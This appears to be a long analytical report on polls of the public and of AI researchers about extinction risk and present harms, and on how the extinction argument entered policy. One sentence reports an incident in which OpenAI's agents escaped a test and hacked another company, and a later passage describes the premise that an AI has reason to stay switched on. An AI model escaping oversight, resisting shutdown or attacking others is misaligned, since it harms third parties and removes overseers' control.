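Polls have found the public concerned about both human control of AI and its effects on workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think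 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) raised both concerns. His main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on another September poll, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that they were also concerned about jobs. In May, 78% had told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to replace human workers.

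Pollsters have to repeat the same questions to find out whether the two concerns are rising together. McClain and Park (2026) did this for the Pew Research Center in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, YouGov did it in 2025, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated several questions the following March.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the US over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
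| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37% in March 2025 | 43% in June 2025 |
| Very concerned about misleading deepfakes (YouGov) | 58% in March 2025 | 63% in June 2025 |
| AI will reduce jobs in my industry, workers only (YouGov) | 48% in August 2024 | 31% in June 2025 |
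| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54% in April 2025 | 64% in March 2026 |

Fear of extinction and several other concerns have grown, but the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell. That fall could suggest distraction, though it was measured over a longer period than the rise in fear of extinction, so the two may not have happened at the same time. Workers' fear of losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35% between 2023 and 2025. The rise in fear of extinction, from 37% to 43%, is only just larger than chance could easily produce, given YouGov's margin of error of about four points. YouGov's later article *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports growing worry among liberals.

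McClain and Park found that the share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, after two years of improving attitudes to AI among Americans.

Both concerns are therefore widespread, and both have probably grown since 2024, but none of these polls put both questions, in the same words, to comparable samples at the start and end of that period. Even if both concerns have grown, fear of extinction might still be keeping concern about jobs lower than it would otherwise be. Better AI could make people more afraid of losing their jobs and of losing control of AI, and so could incidents such as the one last summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

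Respondents can also call two goals very important without ranking them, so forced choices are better evidence of priorities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from late September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse could include both present fraud and future biological weapons, so this question did not quite separate present harms from extinction. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs came first and existential risk last, came closer to doing so.

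Comparing different pollsters' results is risky because small changes in wording matter. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, set out five questions about the pace of AI:

| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% yes |
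| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems? | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast? | 64% yes |
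| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

CBS News and Quinnipiac offered almost the same four choices within two weeks of each other, but 12% chose to stop development in the CBS News poll, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's wording gave people a reason to stop and implied that development could resume later, which probably explains much of the gap. The January and October figures shouldn't be read as a trend, because one question was about the use of AI and the other was about its progress.

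On the evidence so far, talk of extinction does not make the public noticeably less worried about present harms. It is less clear whether this holds after months of exposure, or when people have to choose which risks to prioritize. To test this, researchers could pay volunteers to get their AI news from one of two feeds for several months, one of which would replace some stories about present harms with stories about extinction. They could then give each volunteer money to divide between campaigns on different AI risks.

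### Journalists

Hoes and Gilardi note that alarming headlines about AI are often about extinction, but this doesn't mean extinction makes up a large share of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured that share in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then used a language model to find 12,385 that described some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories.

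Of the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic or environmental harms, such as inequality, 31.1% covered malicious use, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered the safety and failures of AI systems. An article could count in more than one category. The last category includes loss of control over AI, but also everyday faults such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so articles about an AI system escaping control and killing everyone were probably well under a fifth of the total. System safety was not the most covered category in any of the six countries. Its highest share was 21.4%, in Israel.

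Within that category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about mass harm, extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning ones tended to write about unreliable systems. A reader's impression of how much the press talks about extinction may therefore depend a good deal on which outlets they read.

These figures contradict the idea that extinction dominated the news, but they don't show whether it displaced other topics. Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of coverage, so their totals can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer after the warnings of 2023. They also could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. If paywalled newspapers cover AI differently, the shares would be wrong for the press as a whole.

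Researchers could test whether warnings about extinction displace coverage of present harms by counting daily stories about both in the same outlets before and after prominent warnings. Some warnings happen to come out during a war or an election and get little coverage. If stories about present harms became rarer after the well-covered warnings but not after the little-covered ones, the warnings would be the likely cause.

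### Funders

The forum post listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which are major funders of AI ethics. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000 over the same period. MacArthur increased its funding of AI for the People from $100,000 a year to $175,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

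Funding for AI ethics therefore did not collapse in 2023. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the spring's warnings. The list also covers only two funders and three recipients. Those recipients include some of the best-known critics of the AI industry, so the list would not include a less famous group that lost its funding.

Displacement is also unlikely at Ford and MacArthur. Effective altruist donors mostly give money that would never have gone to research on biased algorithms, and these foundations' support for AI ethics did not depend on what those donors did. Competition is more likely within a single budget, such as a government research agency's. Ahmed, for example, traced about $20 million in National Science Foundation grants to the AI safety community. If Congress or a donor added that sum to the agency's budget, no other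 researchers lost funding. If it came from existing funds, other researchers received less, though not necessarily those who study present harms.

The claim that talk of extinction takes money from work on present harms remains untested. Researchers could test it by finding public agencies and foundations that started programmes on extinction risk, and comparing their later spending on present harms with that of similar funders that started none. They would also have to record whether each programme came with new money.

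### Lawmakers

Policymakers still addressed present harms after extinction became news. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights. The forum post counted Britain's AI summit that November as weak evidence that talk of extinction does distract from present harms, because three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers had said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms.

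Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate issues such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article about AI and the global South. A Lords committee added that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out. At least one legislature was therefore aware that it could be distracted, though this doesn't show that it avoided distraction.

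Counting the topics in a law or a summit programme is a poor test of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because a government can mention a problem without devoting much time, staff or enforcement to it. The forum writer looked for a precedent in climate change, since attention to it might have distracted governments from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over three decades, though not in poorer countries. Nobody knows whether it would have fallen faster if governments had paid less attention to climate change, or whether they would do more about AI's present harms if they heard less about extinction.

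An experiment could avoid that difficulty. Researchers could offer legislators' offices briefings on AI, choosing at random whether each office's briefing covered extinction, present harms or both. Over the next year, they could record which AI problems each office asked about in hearings, which bills it sponsored and how much staff time it spent on each problem. If offices briefed on both did less about present harms than offices briefed only on present harms, that would be direct evidence that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers.

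## What AI researchers believe and how survey wording affects it

Politicians and journalists who can't judge the extinction argument themselves often ask what AI researchers think of it, but two large surveys of researchers seem to have opposite results.

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results for 2,778 people. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses and found that only 3% named existential risk.

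Newspapers reported the AI Impacts survey as researchers giving AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's public summary of its own survey, gave the headline answer "Our survey suggests not". Neither headline follows from the figures. Both sets of figures can be right, because the AI Impacts survey measured how probable researchers think a catastrophe is and the UCL survey measured what they worry about first.

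### Probability and priority

Suppose that all 100 researchers in a department put the chance of extinction at 5% and think AI is already filling the internet with false information. If asked for their one main worry, nearly all of them might say misinformation. The AI Impacts question would then produce a median of 5%, while the share naming extinction in response to the UCL question would be close to zero. Conversely, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance might still name it as their main worry, because it would be so much worse than anything else.

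Asking people to name only one worry understates how many people hold each worry. AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and some of those scenarios resemble UCL's categories.

| Subject | AI Impacts, 2023: deserves substantial or extreme concern | UCL, 2024: named as the main worry |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
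| Dangerous people using AI | 73% | 10.6% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
| Loss of work | 47% | 7.1% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the wording and samples differ, but the UCL survey shows the same pattern within a single group of people. Only 1.1% named training data as their main worry, yet more than 65% wanted some limit on the text and images that companies may use to train their models. Similarly, the 3% figure for existential risk doesn't show that researchers were unconcerned about it.

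The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues read 3,718 written answers and gave each up to three labels. They labelled 3.4% of answers "existential risk", but counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Someone who wrote about losing control of AI may have had much the same danger in mind. Because one answer could carry several labels, the combined share must lie between 4.0%, if the answers overlapped completely, and 8.4%, if they didn't overlap at all. Including the vaguer labels "advanced AI" and "safety" would raise the upper limit to 12.0%, which is more than the largest single category, malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

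Even 12% would be a small minority, so the survey refutes the claim that AI researchers regard extinction as the field's main problem. Choosing from a list of possible harms, researchers and the British public also picked the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. But O'Donovan and colleagues also recommend that policymakers work on harms already of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A ranking of worries can't justify that advice, because a government deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile needs to know how probable the danger is, and UCL didn't ask respondents to estimate that.

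Beliefs about future AI explain some of the variation. UCL found that 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype.

### What the 5% refers to

AI Impacts asked about extreme outcomes in four ways. Nearly everyone answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and each person also got one of the other three, chosen at random.

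| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

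The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction by AI in general. Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because the first is only one form of the second. People often judge a specific story more probable than a broader event that includes it, and that may have happened here. But the median doubled mostly because respondents tended to write 5% or 10%, so it moves from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer at least 10%. The share who did was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, a difference that chance could easily produce. The medians therefore don't show that researchers consider loss of control twice as dangerous as AI in general.

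The questions covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none of these figures is the probability that everyone dies. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says she can't tell from the results how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers more often express concern about issues other than extinction. A fair summary of the median is that researchers put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5%, not that they see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone.

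Researchers can also be optimistic about AI while giving disaster a 5% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In UCL's survey, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks and only 9% said the opposite, according to Tech Brew (2025), which covered the first release of the results. Someone who thinks a good future is most likely can still reasonably want precautions against a bad one.

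### How wording moves the numbers

Elsewhere in the AI Impacts survey, small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. The researchers asked some people for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task, and others for the probability that such machines would exist by a given year. Answers to one version implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the other implied 34. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the expected date from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job.

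By comparison, the four questions about extreme outcomes gave similar results, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the finding is robust. But all four asked for an ordinary percentage, so their similarity doesn't test the effect of a different format. In a forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

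Grace doubts that this undermines her results. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why so many would choose 5%. Many also chose 10% or more. People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and had presumably encountered other rare events in the meantime, gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good reasons to doubt that researchers really meant one in 20 million. But there could still be a smaller distortion, in which people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" and would write 1% or 0.5% if the form encouraged finer distinctions.

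Answers also depend on the future that a question asks people to imagine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected expert forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The experts' answers implied a risk five times as high if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 1% in the slow case and 5% in the rapid case, but one thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and the other thinks it has an 80% chance. If a question doesn't mention speed, the first should answer 1.8% and the second 4.2%. They would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, though they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

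### Response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. The UCL figures differ because the two teams counted at different stages.

| Stage | UCL | Share of those invited | AI Impacts | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% | about 20,000 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% | 2,778 | 15% |
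| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3% | 2,650 | 14% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% | up to 2,778, depending on the question | 15% |

UCL's 7.6% includes 3,335 people whose answers do not appear in the results. The 4% is a fairer description of the evidence, but AI Impacts compares it with a figure for its own survey that counts everyone who entered any response. Counted the same way at both ends, AI Impacts did about twice as well as UCL among starters and 2.6 times as well among finishers, not nearly four times as well. (UCL's starters may also include a few people who opened the survey and answered nothing, whom AI Impacts leaves out of its 15%.)

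In the UCL survey, 30% of those who started dropped out, compared with about 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The UCL team then excluded a fifth of the completed surveys because the respondents had not ticked a consent box. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders, while UCL paid nothing and sent two.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like those who don't. Nobody can check this directly, but it is possible to calculate how different the non-respondents would have to be to change the result. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone contacted would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents shared that view, only nine percentage points below the rate among respondents. The finding that many researchers take the risk seriously is much less sensitive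 to non-response than the exact median. The share giving at least a 5% chance would fall to a quarter only if about 19% of non-respondents held that view, a third of the rate among respondents.

In a similar check of UCL's result, researchers who worry most about extinction remain a small minority. If they were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

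The surveys also drew on different populations. AI Impacts wrote to authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. UCL randomly selected people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint website since 2020, including scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology. A broader sample could produce different answers even with identical questions, because someone who uses machine learning to classify galaxies might worry more about inaccurate results than about losing control of a superintelligence.

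### The case against AI Impacts

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said that the AI Impacts survey favoured alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

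Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but it applies to only one of the four questions about extreme outcomes. The other three don't require respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and their medians were no lower. The question about losing control partly addresses Van Erven's complaint, because it names a cause. Respondents who got it were, if anything, slightly more worried. But "inability to control" is still very vague, and a question that described a particular sequence of events might get quite different answers.

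Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that the survey left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Adding them in proportion to their size would hardly change a median, since purely ethical work made up only 2.9% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller counted. Separate results for ethics researchers would still have been useful, because they are the most likely to dispute the premise. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers, at least among those who replied.

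Critics have also questioned the survey's funding, since AI Impacts gets money from funders who worry about extinction. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to reduce bias by spending about $100,000 on payments to respondents and then introduce bias to please a donor. This is a good reply to the charge of deliberate distortion, but a less convincing one to the milder charge that people who share a funder's outlook will choose questions that reflect it without any pressure. A stronger safeguard is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised data, so critics can reanalyse the answers or repeat the survey with different wording.

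O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for forecasts at all. They say it treats researchers as having privileged access to the truth, hides the diversity of their opinions, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They are right that knowing how to build a language model doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. Their claim about hiding diversity is weaker, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of individual answers, and 64% of their respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues also asked about bias, inequality and authoritarian control, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction.

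AI Impacts' best reply to the concern that activists flooded the survey is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had previously thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those answers meant that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. If activists had flooded the survey, the median should be lower without them. The invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most of these respondents probably did not know they would be asked about extinction.

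This rules out the explanation that the 5% came from people deeply worried about AI. But it doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who don't take part because they dislike the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined, and two of the 12 who answered said they wanted to prevent consequences such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is. And if people who have never thought about a question give the same answer as people who have thought about it a great deal, that answer may come more from a habit of writing 5% for something unlikely than from knowledge of AI.

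Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She thinks they are worth having because the survey showed that some people who worked in AI were worried about extinction, when people used to say that none were. That claim would have been reassuring if true, but the survey refutes it whether the right figure is 2% or 10%.

### Smaller and more selective groups

A 2025 survey of AI experts suggests that researchers disagree about AI risk partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments for it. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the premise in the extinction argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

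Some sceptics would probably change their minds if they knew the argument better, as advocates may conclude. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, and people who find it silly stop early. A survey about AI safety is also likely to attract people interested in AI safety. If so, an even smaller share of the whole field knows the term, and concern across the field may be lower than 78%.

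Selection is most obvious among people who work on AI risk for a living. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median estimate of existential risk was 25%, several times the figure for AI researchers in general. People who think the risk is negligible rarely build a career on preventing it, so we should expect a high figure from this group whatever the true risk is. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos by its central figures, and then polled them. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking in the field. These leaders may well know the arguments better than anyone else, and their estimates are a good guide to what the safety community believes, but an official who cites 25% as the opinion of "AI experts" is misleading the public.

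An earlier forecasting study, which Grace and colleagues summarise, asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The groups were small, with only 15 existential risk specialists, but the order fits the pattern that people closer to the subject are more worried. Superforecasters have the best record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so it is unclear how much extra weight their low figure deserves.

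Interviews can reveal reasoning that survey percentages leave out, but they reach far fewer people. The Attack Surface, a newsletter whose writer also wrote one such study, reports that 20 of 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They feared that AI would improve much faster than people's ability to oversee it. The interviewees were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 59% to 93%.

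The academics in the study were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive progress. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, because they use models before the public sees them. But people who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to join the companies trying to build it, where their colleagues and share options encourage the belief. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Researchers who expect faster progress don't always worry more. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main concern.

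### Opinion since 2024

AI Impacts has asked some identical questions since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion has changed. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and the open letters appeared, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet this evidently didn't make the field as a whole more fearful, since the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the two original ones answered much like the rest.

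Both large surveys are now old. As Tech Brew pointed out, UCL finished its fieldwork before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They were badly wrong on the kind of question where AI researchers should have an advantage. That is a reason to survey them again, though it gives no reason to think their 5% was too low rather than too high.

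AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a user looked for newer surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' FAQ, which mentions that the paper on the 2023 survey had just been published, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

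More recent evidence mainly concerns how fast AI should develop. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster, and most of the rest chose the current speed. A year later, about four in ten of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

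As with the polls of the public, these figures don't establish a trend, because the survey questions differed. A researcher could oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" but be happy with the current speed, or want to restrain a few frontier companies but hope for faster progress in medical AI. The samples also differed, and a poll of safety researchers would show a majority for slowing down even if views in the rest of the field hadn't changed. Opinion may still have changed a lot since 2024, given what AI systems have done in that time.

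The same caution applies to statements by AI company employees. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. OpenAI's chief scientist was among them, so the concern is no longer confined to junior staff or people who have resigned. But the number of signatures doesn't show how widely employees share the concern, since those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement. The statement also asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, rather than to slow it now, so a person could sign it while hoping the tools would never be needed.

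## How the argument entered policy

Ministers probably heard the extinction argument more from people who wrote open letters, sat on advisory boards or ran AI companies than from surveys. Campaigners and academics were the most visible among them in 2023, but company staff had become the most visible by late 2026. Between those dates, many governments lost interest in the subject, although its advocates were well funded.

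### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and governments to step in if they refused, but no leading company stopped. It mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Musk, who was also an adviser to the institute (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

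In May the Center for AI Safety, a campaign group, published a statement that asked for less than the March letter. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't say what should be done about the risk. People who disagreed about remedies could therefore sign it, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose companies the March letter had asked to stop. The academics who signed gave the statement scientific authority, and the executives' signatures made it news.

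The executives could already reach ministers before the statement came out. On 24 May, six days earlier, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they mentioned "existential threats" in their joint account of the meeting.

In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues, who criticize the extinction argument, cite the speech as a sign that the argument was already affecting policy. The speech shows how quickly a campaign group's wording could reach a senior politician. It is weaker evidence of an effect on law, because the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and most of the act deals with present uses such as hiring and policing. Legislators did add duties for the makers of the most capable general models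 in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT had given them a separate reason to do so.

### Bletchley and its advisers

Rishi Sunak's government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. It listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity threats among the risks of the most advanced systems, and also included concerns about fairness, privacy and human rights. It mentioned "catastrophic" harm but not extinction. Britain also used the summit to turn a temporary taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which tests new models. In February 2025 a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias.

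Politico had reported in September 2023 that people close to effective altruism, or who shared its worries about AI, had gained influence over Sunak's policy. The taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had written that spring about the danger of "God-like AI". When the government appointed him in June, it tried to deal with his financial conflict of interest by announcing that he would sell his holdings in companies that built AI models. But critics objected mainly to the range of people ministers were listening to, which the sale did not address.

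Bengio sat on the taskforce's advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, a researcher who later became head of safety at a US government centre. In September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios. The three roles spanned about three years, and both governments he had worked with might regulate OpenAI. Governments that want to test advanced models have few other people with his expertise to hire, but this leaves officials heavily dependent on one circle of experts both to warn of the risk and to assess that warning.

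### Fellows and bills in America

Politico's second investigation, in October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from regulating current AI products. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy said that Horizon ran the programme independently.

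That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so they tend to accept experts whom someone else pays.

Funding a fellow's salary gives the funder a connection, but it doesn't show that the fellow changed a bill. Three years later, there was little federal legislation to examine for such an effect. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled. The fellows may have influenced which questions senators asked, but any donors who wanted a federal law on extinction risk had not got one.

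Advocates were more directly involved in California, where the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill, SB 1047. It proposed an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large companies. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". OpenAI opposed it, although Altman had signed the one-sentence statement the year before. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

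### The retreat of 2025

Policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, as Brookings observed with approval. The French hosts called it an "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Extinction risk faded from governments' agenda even though Open Philanthropy kept funding the field generously in 2025. Funding was therefore not enough to keep it there, which is a problem for the view that money and organisation explain the argument's success.

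The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the extinction argument, and Vance evidently did not want to discuss it. This counts against the claim by Bareis and colleagues that Vance's ties to Andreessen and another investor, Peter Thiel, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. These men used their access to power for other purposes.

### A review that was meant to be neutral

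Governments at Bletchley had also asked for a regular scientific review, which would give them something other than open letters to rely on. Peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI was scarce. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases in September 2024 and were left with 81 papers after removing duplicates and those that only touched on the subject. They found many of the papers' claims bold but unsupported. Some papers, for example, assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious, which the extinction argument doesn't require.

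Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China, the European Union and the United Nations but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio, as chair, and his writers had full discretion over the text. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provided the secretariat.

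Bengio, the chair, had a stake in the debate. He had signed both texts of 2023, and his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build a kind of AI that makes predictions but does not act, which the report describes as a promising line of research. But the rest of the team held mixed views. The writers included Charlotte Stix of the safety group Apollo Research and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks society will absorb AI slowly. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey, and Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan.

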